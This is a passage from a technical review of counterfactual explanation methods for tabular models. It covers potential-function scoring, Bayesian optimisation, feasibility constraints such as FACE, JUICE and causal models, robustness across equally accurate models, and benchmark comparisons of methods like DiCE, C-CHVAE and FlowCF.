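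Forests can behave the same way because they are also piecewise constant, as *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) explains. If a smooth model is almost flat between two incomes, a slightly higher threshold can also require a much larger change in income. Spooner and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which of two nearby thresholds is better.

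MOC reduces the problem because it also returns results that narrowly miss the target but require smaller changes to the input. With a target of 8% or less, it could show the rate of 8.1% alongside the options that require larger changes, unless the user filters out invalid results.

### Scoring the change with a potential function

Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with a potential function, which scores each prediction:

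ρ = z² exp(−z²), with z = (f(x) − f(q)) / w

Here q is the factual, x a candidate, and w the width, which is the size of the change the user wants. The potential is zero when the prediction stays the same, and it peaks at about 0.368 when the prediction changes by exactly w. The formula treats rises and falls alike, but it also has one-sided versions. With a width of one percentage point and the version for falls, the scores are:

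| Fall in the rate (points) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0 | 0.195 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.237 | 0.073 | 0.001 |

There is no longer a sudden jump between failure and success, so falls of 0.9 and 1.1 points score almost the same. Very small changes score poorly because they explain little. Very large changes also score poorly, because Spooner and colleagues want counterfactuals that are neither too near nor too far. This is odd for a borrower, since owning a home would lower the rate by 1.5 points but scores worse than the smaller fall to 8.1%.

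The potential doesn't fully solve the threshold problem, because it measures only the change in the prediction. In the tree example, an income of 90,000 scores 0.3608 and an income of 35,000 scores 0.3603. A search for the highest potential would still select the 60,000 increase in income, for a gain of 0.0005 over the smaller increase. Spooner and colleagues also define a set of near-optimal inputs, whose potential is within a chosen fraction of the highest. With a fraction of 1%, both incomes qualify, and a distance penalty could then pick the smaller change. But this fraction is a new cut-off. If the rate at 35,000 were 8.2%, its potential would be about 6% below the highest, and 35,000 would no longer qualify.

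### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

A gradient search on this potential cannot start at the factual, where the slope is zero, and it gets no help from a model made of trees. Spooner and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation instead, which needs only queries and tries to make each one count. It works as follows:

1. Query the model at a few inputs.
2. Fit a surrogate, here a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and a measure of uncertainty for every untested input.
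3. Query the model at the input with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far.
4. Add the answer to the data and repeat from step 2.

The surrogate can predict either the potential or the model's output. Spooner and colleagues choose the output and calculate the potential from it. In an example adapted from their paper, the first two queries show that an income of 30,000 gives no fall in the rate and one of 80,000 gives a fall of two points. With a width of one point, the potentials are 0 and 0.073. A surrogate fitted to these two low potentials has no basis for predicting a high one between them. If it is fitted to the rate instead, it predicts a fall of about one point at some income in between, where the potential peaks, and such an income must exist if the model is continuous.

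The expected improvement is

E[ max(0, ρ(f̂(x)) − ρ_best) ]

where f̂(x) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction and ρ_best the highest potential so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that the surrogate considers falls of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points equally likely at an income of 55,000. The potentials are 0.195, 0.368 and 0.237, and ρ_best is 0.073, so the expected improvement is the average of 0.122, 0.295 and 0.164, or about 0.19. The Gaussian process does the same calculation with a normal distribution instead of three values.

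Modelling the output also saves queries when a person has several questions. The same surrogate can help find both a one-point and a two-point fall, because only the potential differs between them.

In a small test on a logistic regression with two features, the search reached the target region after seven or eight queries when the surrogate modelled the output, but had made no meaningful progress after eight when it modelled the potential. Spooner and colleagues then ran a larger test with a logistic regression on census data. They took people under 30 whom the model gave at least a 90% probability of a high income, and looked for changes that would lower this to 50%. Their method reached the highest potential of the four they compared. Random search came close and beat both ordinary Bayesian optimisation and a search with estimated gradients. The choice of what to model therefore mattered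 more than the use of Bayesian optimisation. The suggested changes were poor advice, however, because every method raised age by more than 15 years on average.

Spooner and colleagues prove that their search converges to a global optimum as the number of queries grows without limit, but a search with a finite number of queries isn't guaranteed to find one.

### The taxi example

The regression test used a boosted-tree model that predicts the duration of taxi trips in New York. The factual was a one-person trip of 0.41 km on a Monday in May at 10 a.m. The search could add up to two passengers, move the weekday and the hour by up to two steps in either direction, and change the distance by up to one standard deviation. Spooner and colleagues asked for longer trips and limited how many features could change:

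| Requested change in duration | Features allowed to change | Passengers | Weekday | Hour | Distance | Change reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 3 | same | same | same | −0.31 km | +10.1% |
| +20% | 1 | same | same | same | +2.16 km | +19.6% |
| +20% | 2 | same | Wednesday | same | +1.12 km | +19.5% |
| +20% | 3 | same | Tuesday | 9 a.m. | +1.18 km | +19.9% |
| +20% | 4 | +2 | Saturday | 11 a.m. | +0.92 km | +20.9% |
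| +50% | 3 | same | Tuesday | 9 a.m. | +2.45 km | +50.0% |
| +100% | 3 | +2 | Wednesday | same | +3.67 km | +56.7% |
| +100% | no limit | +2 | Wednesday | 11 a.m. | +3.89 km | +57.9% |

If only one input can change, increasing the predicted trip time by 20% means driving 2.16 km further. If the weekday can change as well, 1.12 km is enough. Allowing a third change raises the extra distance to 1.18 km, although the two-change solution is still permitted. The search selects the three-change solution because its prediction is closer to +20%, at 19.9% instead of 19.5%. The objective doesn't measure how far the input has moved, so the method doesn't have to compare a change of weekday with a change in kilometres, but it doesn't minimize the change either.

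When asked to double the predicted duration, the search reached an increase of only about 57%. Spooner and colleagues used brute force to confirm that the permitted changes could not reach some of their targets. With a strict target interval, the search would have reported only that no counterfactual exists. The potential still ranks the failed attempts, so the search can return the best one, which shows the user roughly how far the prediction can go.

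In the +10% row, the model oddly predicts a longer duration when the trip is shortened to about 100 metres. Spooner and colleagues suggest traffic or location as possible reasons. A developer could use such a result to find where the model needs checking.

The example is weak evidence about categorical features. The search treated the weekday as a number and moved it at most two steps from Monday, back to Saturday or forward to Wednesday, so it could never propose Thursday or Friday. The Gaussian process also assumes that neighbouring values give similar predictions, which is doubtful for Sunday and Monday and meaningless for types of housing. Spooner and colleagues note that existing versions of Bayesian optimisation for mixed variables could replace theirs, but they did not test one.

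### Extending WhatIf and NICE to intervals

WhatIf and NICE avoid this problem because they copy whole categories from past records. Dandl and colleagues' version of WhatIf already accepts a range of predictions as its target. A single value would rarely work, since probably no record has precisely that prediction.

Dandl and colleagues extended NICE to regression with two changes. The original starts from a correctly classified record, but a regressor's predictions are almost never exactly right, so the new version accepts a record if its prediction lies in the interval and differs from the true outcome by no more than a user-set margin. The new version also rewards copying a value by how much this reduces the distance to the interval, instead of how much it raises the class score.

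Dandl and colleagues demonstrate the method on data about retinol, a form of vitamin A, in the blood of 315 people. The 13 features include numbers, such as age and blood beta-carotene, and categories, such as sex, smoking status and vitamin use. For one person, a regression tree predicted a retinol level of 342.92 ng/ml, leaving a gap of 157.08 to the target of at least 500. If copying one value raised the prediction to 420, the gap would shrink to 80, a gain of 77.08. Predictions of 500 and 700 would both close the gap completely, but Spooner and colleagues' potential with a width of 157.08 would score them 0.37 and 0.03 respectively.

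A higher beta-carotene level was enough to reach the target, but changing age alone had no effect. No category had to change, so the example shows that NICE works with mixed inputs but not how well it selects between numerical and categorical changes.

The margin in this example was only 0.5 ng/ml. A strict margin makes the starting record more trustworthy but leaves fewer records to choose from, so the nearest suitable one may be further away. If no record meets the margin, NICE cannot start its search.

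### Which regression tests include categories?

The most systematic comparison of regression methods is the CEL benchmark, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026. It lists no categorical features for any of its five regression datasets, which range from two numerical features in a synthetic dataset to 61 in the largest.

Furman and colleagues compared Wachter and colleagues' method with the Bayesian optimisation of Spooner and colleagues on finding counterfactuals that raise the prediction by 20% of the outcome's range. Wachter and colleagues' method took 7.4 seconds and Bayesian optimisation took 69.5. Both missed the target prediction by about 0.1 on average, but Wachter and colleagues' method produced counterfactuals in denser regions of the data. Furman and colleagues conclude that this method is clearly preferable for regression.

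The comparison supports this conclusion only for models like the linear regressions and neural networks in the test. Both have useful gradients, whereas a forest has none for Wachter and colleagues' method to follow. The accuracy was also unimpressive. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the requested increase was 0.2, and the average miss of 0.1 was half of that. Returning the original input unchanged would have missed by 0.2.

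Rasouli and Yu tested CARE, their genetic search method, on Boston house price data with 12 numerical features and only one categorical feature. Using a boosted-tree model, CARE found counterfactuals with predicted prices in the desired interval for all 100 houses tested. With only its basic objectives, it changed 2.25 features on average. They compared CARE with other methods only on classifiers, so we can't tell from this test how it ranks for regression.

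Zhao and colleagues provide a direct comparison on mixed inputs. One of their regressors predicts used-car prices from three numerical features and the fuel type, and another predicts house prices from five numerical features and one categorical feature. Their method trains an encoder to represent a record without the information that determines its price. A decoder combines this representation with a desired price to produce a new record. To explain a prediction, the method moves the desired price step by step from the current prediction towards the target, decodes a record at each step, and runs the regressor on it. It stops once the regressor's prediction is within the tolerance.

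They compared it with a gradient search in a latent space and with two methods described earlier, the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise and the reinforcement learning method of Samoilescu and colleagues. The target was 0.2 above the current prediction on a normalised scale:

| Method | Valid, cars | Valid, houses | Seconds per car | Seconds per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 89.5% | 91.2% | 0.007 | 0.008 |
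| Latent gradient search | 70.9% | 71.2% | 1.568 | 3.465 |
| Prototype-guided search | 58.7% | 67.5% | 1.345 | 2.164 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 85.3% | 0.085 | 0.095 |

The comparison puts the last two methods at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues divided the prices into 20 classes because the software they used supported these methods only for classification. A search for a class can stop at any price within it, so it can miss a particular price. Samoilescu and colleagues' design includes a reward for regressors, and using it would have made the test fairer.

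The distances are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues define proximity as the L2 norm of the change and sparsity as its L1 norm. The L1 norm of a change is always at least as large as its L2 norm, yet for the prototype-guided search on cars, they report an L1 value of 0.014 and an L2 value of 1.075. The two measures must use different scales or differ from their stated definitions, so the results don't show which method stays closest to the factual. They also don't report how often each method changed the fuel type.

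Röber and colleagues also used mixed inputs, but held most of the categories fixed. Their random forest predicts Dutch house prices from ten features, and the counterfactuals could not change the postcode area, energy efficiency or monument status. The study compared four groups, 236 people in total, who saw a single counterfactual, a range of values for each feature, feature importance scores or no explanation. When participants could see the model's prediction, those given ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than those given no explanation. Single counterfactuals had a smaller effect that was not significant (p = 0.079), and the differences between the types of explanation were not significant either. None of the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the model's output for a new house.

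## What makes a counterfactual feasible, and how much cost does feasibility add?

A house cannot move to another postcode area, so it makes sense that Röber and colleagues kept that feature fixed. Researchers often call counterfactuals that respect such limits feasible, but they use the word for different requirements. Kuratomi, Miliou and colleagues (2024), in *Ijuice*, mean that only changeable features change, in possible directions, to values within the observed range. Duong and colleagues mean that the changes agree with cause and effect. Altogether there are four requirements, and a counterfactual can meet one while failing another:

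| Requirement | Example of a failure | Usual way to impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent encoding | Education changes from "high school" to "some college", but its numerical code stays at 9 instead of rising to 10 | rules that tie columns together |
| Changes the person can make | Income rises by 5,000 and country of birth changes | fixed features and one-way bounds |
| A combination that occurs in real data | An income of 95,000 from a temporary job, with free housing | density terms, paths through data, links to records |
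| Agreement with cause and effect | A 30-year-old gains a doctorate and is still 30 | a causal model |

The first failure can occur in the Adult census data, which record education both as a category and as a number. In the third, each value is ordinary by itself, so checking each column against a reasonable range doesn't show that the data support the whole record, as Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) point out in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. In the last, a 30-year-old with a doctorate is a plausible record, but the change is impossible, and no test of the finished record can detect that.

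### Hard constraints and penalties

The simplest rules fix a feature or let it move in only one direction. Virgolin and Fracaros wrote such rules by hand for five datasets in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*. In their version of the German credit data, 8 of the 20 features had to stay the same and 3 could only increase. Categorical features could either change freely or not at all, so these rules cannot allow a move from a bachelor's degree to a master's while forbidding the reverse. Numbering the levels solves this for education, but housing types have no natural order, so somebody has to list the permitted changes.

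Such rules can completely change which features a counterfactual alters. For one applicant in the German credit data, Turbal and colleagues first obtained a counterfactual that changed the person's age. After they held age constant and limited the number of changes, their method reduced the loan's amount and duration instead.

Fixing a feature is a hard constraint, because the search rejects every candidate that breaks it. Many methods treat plausibility as a penalty and minimise

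cost(x, x′) + μ · violation(x′)

where μ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose an unusual counterfactual has a cost of 0.05 and a violation of 1, and an ordinary one has a cost of 0.20 and no violation. With μ = 0.1, the totals are 0.15 and 0.20, so the unusual one wins. With μ = 0.2, they are 0.25 and 0.20, and the ordinary one wins. A hard constraint would always select the ordinary one, but would return nothing if only the unusual one existed. Penalties suit density, which is a matter of degree. They do not suit country of birth, because a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty.

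A method can be defined with a hard constraint but implemented with a penalty. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, require the counterfactual's density in the desired class to exceed a threshold. But they train their generator, DensityFlow, with a penalty for falling below the threshold. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and a weight of 0 removes the requirement.

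### FACE: a path through dense data

A counterfactual can be an ordinary record and still be hard to reach from where the applicant stands. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for a route through past records. It works as follows:

1. Link each record to others nearby.
2. Remove links that break the user's conditions, such as a step from an older person to a younger one.
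3. Give each remaining link a weight that depends on its length and on the density of the data around it.
4. Select as targets the records with a high enough density and a confident enough prediction of the desired class.
5. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, to find the target with the lowest total weight.

The total weight approximates

∫ f(p(γ(t))) ‖γ′(t)‖ dt

where γ is the path, p is the density, and f is a positive function that is larger where data are sparse. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, uses the negative logarithm of the density for f. With that choice, a direct step of length 0.25 through a region with a density of 0.05 has a weight of 0.25 × 3.00 = 0.75. A detour of length 0.30 at a density of 0.40 has a weight of 0.30 × 0.92, or about 0.27, so the longer route wins.

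Categorical inputs make it harder to judge whether the line between two records is dense enough. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes a strict rule, under which every point on the line must exceed a density threshold, and a looser rule, under which only the average must. Densities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 along a line would fail the strict rule at a threshold of 0.3 but pass the looser one, since their average is 0.4. However, a line from a renter to a homeowner passes through values that don't represent any type of housing. If the density there is zero, as it should be, both rules forbid every change of housing. Mixed inputs therefore need a separate rule for changes of category.

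FACE returns a real record, so the record's encoding is coherent, and the path to it suggests intermediate goals. But the records on the path belong to different customers, so the path is not evidence that any one person has ever moved from the first record to the last.

The graph can also require a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), memory use in the CARLA library's implementation grows with the square of the number of records. The 48,842 records in Adult would need about 2.4 billion entries, so the researchers used only a sample of their data. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that FACE's developers got the most feasible results when they used a distance limit to decide which records to link in the graph.

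### JUICE: a link to a training example

A model may approve an input in a region where the training data contain no approved customers. JUICE, which Kuratomi and colleagues introduced in 2022, guards against this by requiring counterfactuals to be justified. A counterfactual is justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training record and every point on the path has the desired prediction. For mixed features, the path changes a category in a single switch, an ordered feature one level at a time, and a number in small steps.

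Whether a path works can depend on the order of its steps. In the loan example, change A sets the income to 50,000 and gives a score of 0.50. Record 3 is an approved renter with an income of 45,000, a 40-month loan and a permanent job. Lowering A's income first reduces the score to 0.45, which the bank would refuse, so that path fails. Shortening the loan first raises the score to 0.66, and lowering the income then reduces it to 0.61. Job type has no effect on the score, so this path reaches record 3.

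JUICE starts from the nearest feasible record with the desired class and changes features in a fixed order. It guarantees a link to only one record, which may itself be unusual. Kuratomi and colleagues classed the least likely 5% of records in the desired class as outliers. They found that, on average across 14 datasets, 9.5% of JUICE's links led to an outlier, about twice the rate for records picked at random. In one census dataset, the share was 47.3%.

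Their 2024 successor, iJUICE, considers the k nearest records with the desired class, 10 by default, and allows the steps in any order. An integer program selects the counterfactual that minimises

λ · distance − (1 − λ) · (number of linked records)/k

Suppose one candidate has a distance of 0.10 and links to 2 of 10 records, while another has a distance of 0.15 and links to 6. With λ = 0.8, their values are 0.04 and 0, so iJUICE selects the second. With λ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, it selects the first. A greater distance can therefore outweigh the benefit of extra links, but a candidate must have at least one link and satisfy the person's own constraints.

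These constraints apply only to the counterfactual itself. The path linking it to a training record may pass through inputs the applicant could never reach, so it provides evidence about the model but not a route the applicant can follow.

A counterfactual linked to real records may still have a combination of values that none of those records contains. In one Adult example, iJUICE's counterfactual for a single man under 25 changed his marital status to married, his education to some college and his job from sales to a professional one, but left his relationship status as "own child". The two records shown in support describe a single man with that status and a married man with the status "husband", so neither combines marriage with "own child".

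In tests against ten other methods, iJUICE ranked best on average for proximity under two of three distances for mixed features, and Growing Spheres beat it under the third. The comparison favours iJUICE because it minimised whichever distance the test used, while the other methods ran with their default settings.

### Causal models

None of these checks prevents a 30-year-old from gaining a doctorate overnight. A structural causal model can, because it contains equations that predict each feature from its causes. ProCE, Duong and colleagues' genetic search, estimates these equations with LiNGAM, a technique that infers causal direction from data that don't follow a normal distribution. For a feature v that has causes among the other features, ProCE adds to the cost

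( g(causes of v in x′) − x_v )²

where g is the estimated linear equation and x_v the factual value. Suppose the equation predicts an income of 10,000 plus 2,000 per year of education. For an applicant with 10 years of education and an income of 30,000, a candidate with 14 years has a predicted income of 38,000. The cost then includes the expected rise of 8,000.

This formula does not include the candidate's own income. The term raises the cost of more education, but it does not by itself penalise a candidate whose income contradicts the equation. The method also assigns numbers to categories, so an equation that involves housing would depend on the arbitrary order in which the housing categories were numbered.

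Duong and colleagues tested two conditions on the Adult dataset: age must not fall, and a higher level of education requires a higher age. For a network with three hidden layers, 95.6% of ProCE's counterfactuals met both conditions, compared with 92.5% for FACE and 80.4% for DiCE. For a larger network, the shares were 92.9% for ProCE, 76.0% for FACE and 76.4% for DiCE. No method reached 100% on any of the four datasets, and with the larger network DiCE did better than ProCE on two of them. The second condition is lenient, since a counterfactual that adds a doctorate and only one year of age would meet it. A hard bound on age would have guaranteed the first condition without a causal model.

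### Why feasibility cannot lower the minimum cost

Let V be the set of valid counterfactuals, F the feasible ones among them, and x_F the cheapest member of F.

Since x_F also belongs to V, the cheapest member of V costs no more than x_F.
Therefore min_V c ≤ c(x_F) = min_F c.

How much feasibility adds to the cost depends on which changes remain possible. In the loan example, with range-scaled L1, the lowest-cost counterfactual has a cost of 0.20. If the applicant cannot raise their income, they can shorten the loan by ten months, which has the same cost, so the restriction adds nothing. If they can't change the duration either, they have to change their housing, and the minimum cost rises to 1.

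The proof applies to the true minimum under a single cost function. A heuristic may find a lower-cost counterfactual when the candidates are restricted, because it has fewer to search. So comparing two different methods doesn't measure how much cost feasibility adds, because one may search better than the other.

Pawelczyk and colleagues apply this reasoning to data support. They compare c_S, the cost of the nearest counterfactual, with c_D, the cost of the nearest counterfactual that the data support. It follows that c_D ≥ c_S. They call the first counterfactual "sparse", even if it changes many features. They also state that c_D ≤ 2c_S for an ideal generator of realistic records.

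The factor of two applies to the supported point nearest to the sparse counterfactual. It follows from the triangle inequality, because the applicant's own record is also supported and lies only c_S from the sparse counterfactual. But the model may reject that nearest point, so the bound need not hold for the nearest supported approval. If that approval were record 2, at a distance of 1.12, its cost would be 5.6 times that of change A. Pawelczyk and colleagues expect a larger gap in practice because real generators are imperfect.

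### When equally accurate models disagree

Data support may be worth its price if the bank replaces its model. Suppose the current model requires an income of 50,000 and an equally accurate one requires a loan of at most 40 months. The cheapest changes cost 0.20 and 0.16 separately, but satisfying both models costs 0.36. For linear models, Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the average cost of satisfying two models f and g by an expression of the form

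α ( R + E|f(x) − g(x)| )

Here R collects terms for the models' errors and scores among the people they refuse, and α converts scores into distance. E averages over everyone whom at least one model refuses. The bound therefore grows when the models score refused people differently, even if the models are equally accurate overall.

Their experiments used two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. They generated counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others with similar error rates, up to 20 linear models and 10 random forests. The method representing the data-support approach was C-CHVAE, the autoencoder method. Its counterfactuals required larger changes, measured in percentiles, than those of Growing Spheres and Actionable Recourse. They also remained valid on other models more often, in every comparison except when counterfactuals generated for random forests were tested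 on linear models on HELOC.

Even the more robust counterfactuals were not always reliable. When the researchers moved from a linear model to random forests on HELOC, fewer than about one in six counterfactuals from any method remained valid. Both datasets also contain only counts and amounts, so the experiments don't show how much requiring data support adds to a counterfactual's cost when categories can change.

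### ElliCE: a guarantee for many models at once

ElliCE, the method of Turbal and colleagues, doesn't rely on data support to make robustness likely. It considers all models whose training loss is within ε of the best, approximates this set with an ellipsoid, and requires approval from the least favourable model inside. For a linear model with parameters θ and an approval threshold t, the condition is

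θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters change. If x′ᵀH⁻¹x′ is 2 and ε is 0.01, the score must exceed the threshold by 0.2. Raising ε to 0.04 doubles this margin to 0.4. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a larger ε always increases the distance. For neural networks, the result holds for distance measured in the last internal representation, but not necessarily in the original features.

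In one test on neural networks, they altered the weights to produce alternative models with a similar loss. A counterfactual counted as robust only if every alternative accepted it. T:Rex, Delta Robustness and ROAR are earlier methods for robust counterfactuals:

| Dataset | Method | Robust | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | ElliCE | 100% | 5.06 |
| FICO | Delta Robustness | 96% | 5.70 |
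| FICO | T:Rex | 0% | 2.77 |
| German credit | ElliCE | 100% | 4.00 |
| German credit | T:Rex | 99% | 4.23 |
| Diabetes | ElliCE | 98% | 3.22 |
| Diabetes | ROAR | 31% | 1.86 |

On FICO and Diabetes, ElliCE's counterfactuals were 83% and 73% farther from the original input than the least robust ones in the table. On German credit, they were slightly closer than T:Rex's and about equally robust. For FICO and German credit, ElliCE returned the nearest training record that passed its test, so it never constructed a new combination of categories.

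### Density as a guide to agreement

DensityFlow builds on the observation that models tend to disagree where data are sparse. Tan and colleagues train a classifier to recognise the real classes and an extra class of random noise. The classifier's raw score for "approve" minus its raw score for "noise" estimates the logarithm of the density among approved cases, up to a constant. If this estimate is 2 higher for one input than for another, the estimated density is about 7.4 times as high at the first input. The generator uses the estimate to move records towards dense regions.

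DensityFlow's counterfactuals were tested on seven types of model, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. On the Adult dataset, an average of 90.1% were valid for each model, compared with 75.2% for BetaRCE, the best of four other methods. Average validity is a weaker standard than ElliCE's, under which a counterfactual that is valid for only six of seven models counts as a failure. DensityFlow's counterfactuals were also closer to the original inputs, at a distance of 1.60 compared with 2.61 for BetaRCE. This is compatible with the proof above, because BetaRCE may not find the minimum distance. On HELOC, BetaRCE was slightly better on both validity and distance.

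Tests within one method are better evidence of the effect of density. Removing the density term lowered validity from 66.2% to 49.5% on Blood, a small medical dataset, and from 90.1% to 81.5% on Adult. The Adult result is less certain because it varied widely between the five runs. Training with a higher proportion of noise, which makes the density requirement stricter, raised both validity and distance until they levelled off.

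Density can also disadvantage people from small groups, whose ordinary circumstances are rare in the data. Tan and colleagues warn that data support is an imperfect stand-in for legitimacy and recommend reporting results for such groups separately.

### When the applicant falls slightly short

Even if the model stays the same, the applicant may not reach the exact target. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that an optimal counterfactual becomes invalid if the applicant falls short on any feature being changed. If the partial change still led to approval, it would be a counterfactual with a lower cost, so the original would not be optimal. In the loan example, an income of 49,000 instead of 50,000 gives a score of 0.49 and a refusal.

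They therefore add the largest likely setback to the cost when they compare candidates. A pay rise of 20,000 and a loan ten months shorter both cost 0.20. If the pay rise could fall short by 6,000, its cost becomes 0.26. The applicant can set the loan's duration exactly, so the shorter loan still costs 0.20 and is the better choice. This calculation needs no extra queries to the model.

Changes in the features that should stay the same are harder to handle. An applicant whose income falls 1,000 short can earn the difference, but cannot reverse a rise in inflation that makes the bank stricter. Virgolin and Fracaros estimate this risk by querying the model on 64 random variations of each candidate counterfactual.

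Virgolin and Fracaros tested both precautions on five datasets, using a cost that combines Gower's distance with the share of changed features. Without precautions, setbacks typically raised the total cost to 5 to 10 times that of the original plan, and to more than 100 times on Adult. Before any setback, robust counterfactuals cost 1 to 7 times as much as ordinary ones, but they usually needed much less extra effort after one. The precautions for features that should stay the same were less dependable and brought little benefit on the credit data. They chose the possible setbacks themselves, such as savings 10% below plan, so these multiples depend on the researchers' judgement of what is likely to go wrong.

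## How do model-agnostic and gradient-based methods compare on proximity and feasibility?

Most tests of counterfactual methods come from papers that introduce a new method. Each paper uses its own data, models and measures, so results are hard to compare across papers. The CEL benchmark of July 2026 runs 14 methods under the same conditions, so it is the best place to start.

### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

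Thirteen of CEL's 18 datasets are for classification. On each, Furman and colleagues train a logistic regression and a neural network, using five different splits into training and test data. They scale numerical features to between 0 and 1 and choose a target class. Every method explains the same models, using test records that those models put in a different class.

The benchmark measures validity, the share of features that change, the distance to the factual, and the running time. For plausibility, it uses the log-density, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a normalising flow assigns to the counterfactual. The distance combines a Euclidean distance for numbers with a Hamming distance for categories, weighted by the number of features of each type. If the Hamming part is the share of categories that differ, the distance for n features is

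(n_num · ‖Δ‖ + m) / n

where n_num is the number of numerical features, ‖Δ‖ the Euclidean length of the numerical change, and m the number of changed categories. One change of category then costs as much as moving one number by 1/n_num of its range. In the loan example, with two numerical features, that is half the range of incomes, or 50,000. With 14 numerical features, it would be about 7,000. CEL's exchange rate therefore differs from dataset to dataset.

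The main results cover seven methods on seven datasets, four entirely numerical and three mixed. PPCEF, a 2024 method, follows gradients while keeping the density of the counterfactual above a threshold. SACE reuses past cases, and CEGP is the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CADEX | gradients | closest, but less often valid on mixed data |
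| PPCEF | gradients | nearly always valid, second closest, high density |
| DiCE | gradients, in CEL's version | fewest changed features, moderate density |
| CEGP | gradients or estimates from outputs | second fewest changed features, slowest (474 seconds) |
| C-CHVAE | outputs | nearly always valid, third closest, high density, fastest (12 seconds) |
| SACE | outputs, plus past records | farthest from the factual |
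| Artelt and Hammer's method | unclear | validity varied most |

The last method is hard to place because the benchmark paper groups it with density-based optimisation, while Furman and colleagues' software page lists it as heuristic. The paper's conclusion also reports a time of under one second for Wachter and colleagues' method, which is not among the seven methods.

No method was best on every measure, and the model-agnostic and gradient-based methods did not form separate groups in the results. C-CHVAE and SACE are both model-agnostic, but C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were among the closest to the factual and SACE's were the farthest. Among the gradient-based methods, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, but in regions with less data, while PPCEF's were somewhat farther away but in denser regions.

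Of the other seven methods, Wachter and colleagues' search uses gradients, and so does the usual form of CEM, a similar search that checks plausibility with an autoencoder. Spooner and colleagues' Bayesian optimisation only needs to query the model. CEL uses it for regression, where it did worse than Wachter and colleagues' method. The remaining four, AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE and T-CREx, can work from the model's outputs and look for changes that suit many people at once. AReS looks for general rules, and its counterfactuals on the Adult dataset were valid for only 17% of people. GLANCE finds separate changes for separate groups, and its counterfactuals were valid about as often as those from methods that explain one person at a time.

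Feasibility includes both plausibility and actionability, and CEL's density measure covers only plausibility. The library lets users mark features that cannot change, but the published comparison does not report how often each method's counterfactuals were actionable.

### Trading numbers for categories

CEL's distance and sparsity measures each combine numerical and categorical features into one score. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report the two types separately in their FlowCF experiment, which reveals a trade-off between them. They trained one neural network on each of six datasets, four of which have both types of feature. Every method explained the same 1,000 unfavourable predictions per dataset. The table gives the averages, with numerical changes in standard deviations per feature.

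| Method | Uses the model's gradients | Valid | Numerical features changed | Categorical features changed | Average numerical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | yes | 86% | 100% | none, by design | 1.11 |
| DiCE | yes | 100% | 89% | 15% | 0.96 |
| REVISE | yes | 72% | 99% | 17% | 0.82 |
| TABCF | yes | 93% | 90% | 46% | 1.16 |
| C-CHVAE | no | 90% | 100% | 20% | 0.76 |
| DiCoFlex | no | 100% | 95% | 41% | 0.82 |
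| FlowCF | no | 94% | 29% | 39% | 0.23 |

FlowCF changed 29% of numerical features, compared with 89% for DiCE, the next best. Its numerical changes were also the smallest on all six datasets, by a wide margin on the four mixed datasets and a narrow margin on the two entirely numerical ones. But it changed more than twice as many categories as DiCE, and 6% of its counterfactuals failed.

The trade-off between changing numbers and changing categories is clearest on the Adult dataset, which has four numerical and eight categorical features. DiCE changed 1% of the categorical values and moved each numerical value by an average of 2.64 standard deviations, while FlowCF changed 49% and moved each number by an average of 0.05. Summed across one person's features, DiCE's changes come to about 10.6 standard deviations and almost no category changes, and FlowCF's to about 0.2 standard deviations and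 four category changes.

Which of these is nearer to the factual depends on the exchange rate. In the loan example, a change of housing cost as much as 0.42 standard deviations of income under the What-If Tool's distance, and 6.7 under Gower's. Applying these two rates to the Adult averages gives the following total costs, in standard deviations:

| Method | Numerical change per person | Categories changed per person | Cost at 0.42 per category | Cost at 6.7 per category |
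|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowCF | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 26.3 |
| Wachter | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| C-CHVAE | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| REVISE | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 14.3 |
| DiCoFlex | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 28.4 |
| TABCF | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 25.9 |
| DiCE | 10.6 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 11.2 |

FlowCF falls from first place to sixth, and DiCE rises from last to second. FlowCF is the closest method only if a change of category counts as less than about 0.75 standard deviations. Above that, Wachter and colleagues' method is closer, because it never changes a category. In FlowCF's own training, a certain change of category counts as one standard deviation in the proximity term, so even at that rate FlowCF would come second on Adult.

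The experiment does not measure plausibility, so it provides little evidence about feasibility. A counterfactual that changes four categorical features might include a new job, marital status and level of education at once, and the scores do not measure whether such combinations occur in the data. FlowCF can keep chosen features fixed, but the comparison does not test how it performs with this restriction.

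### Is DiCE sparse?

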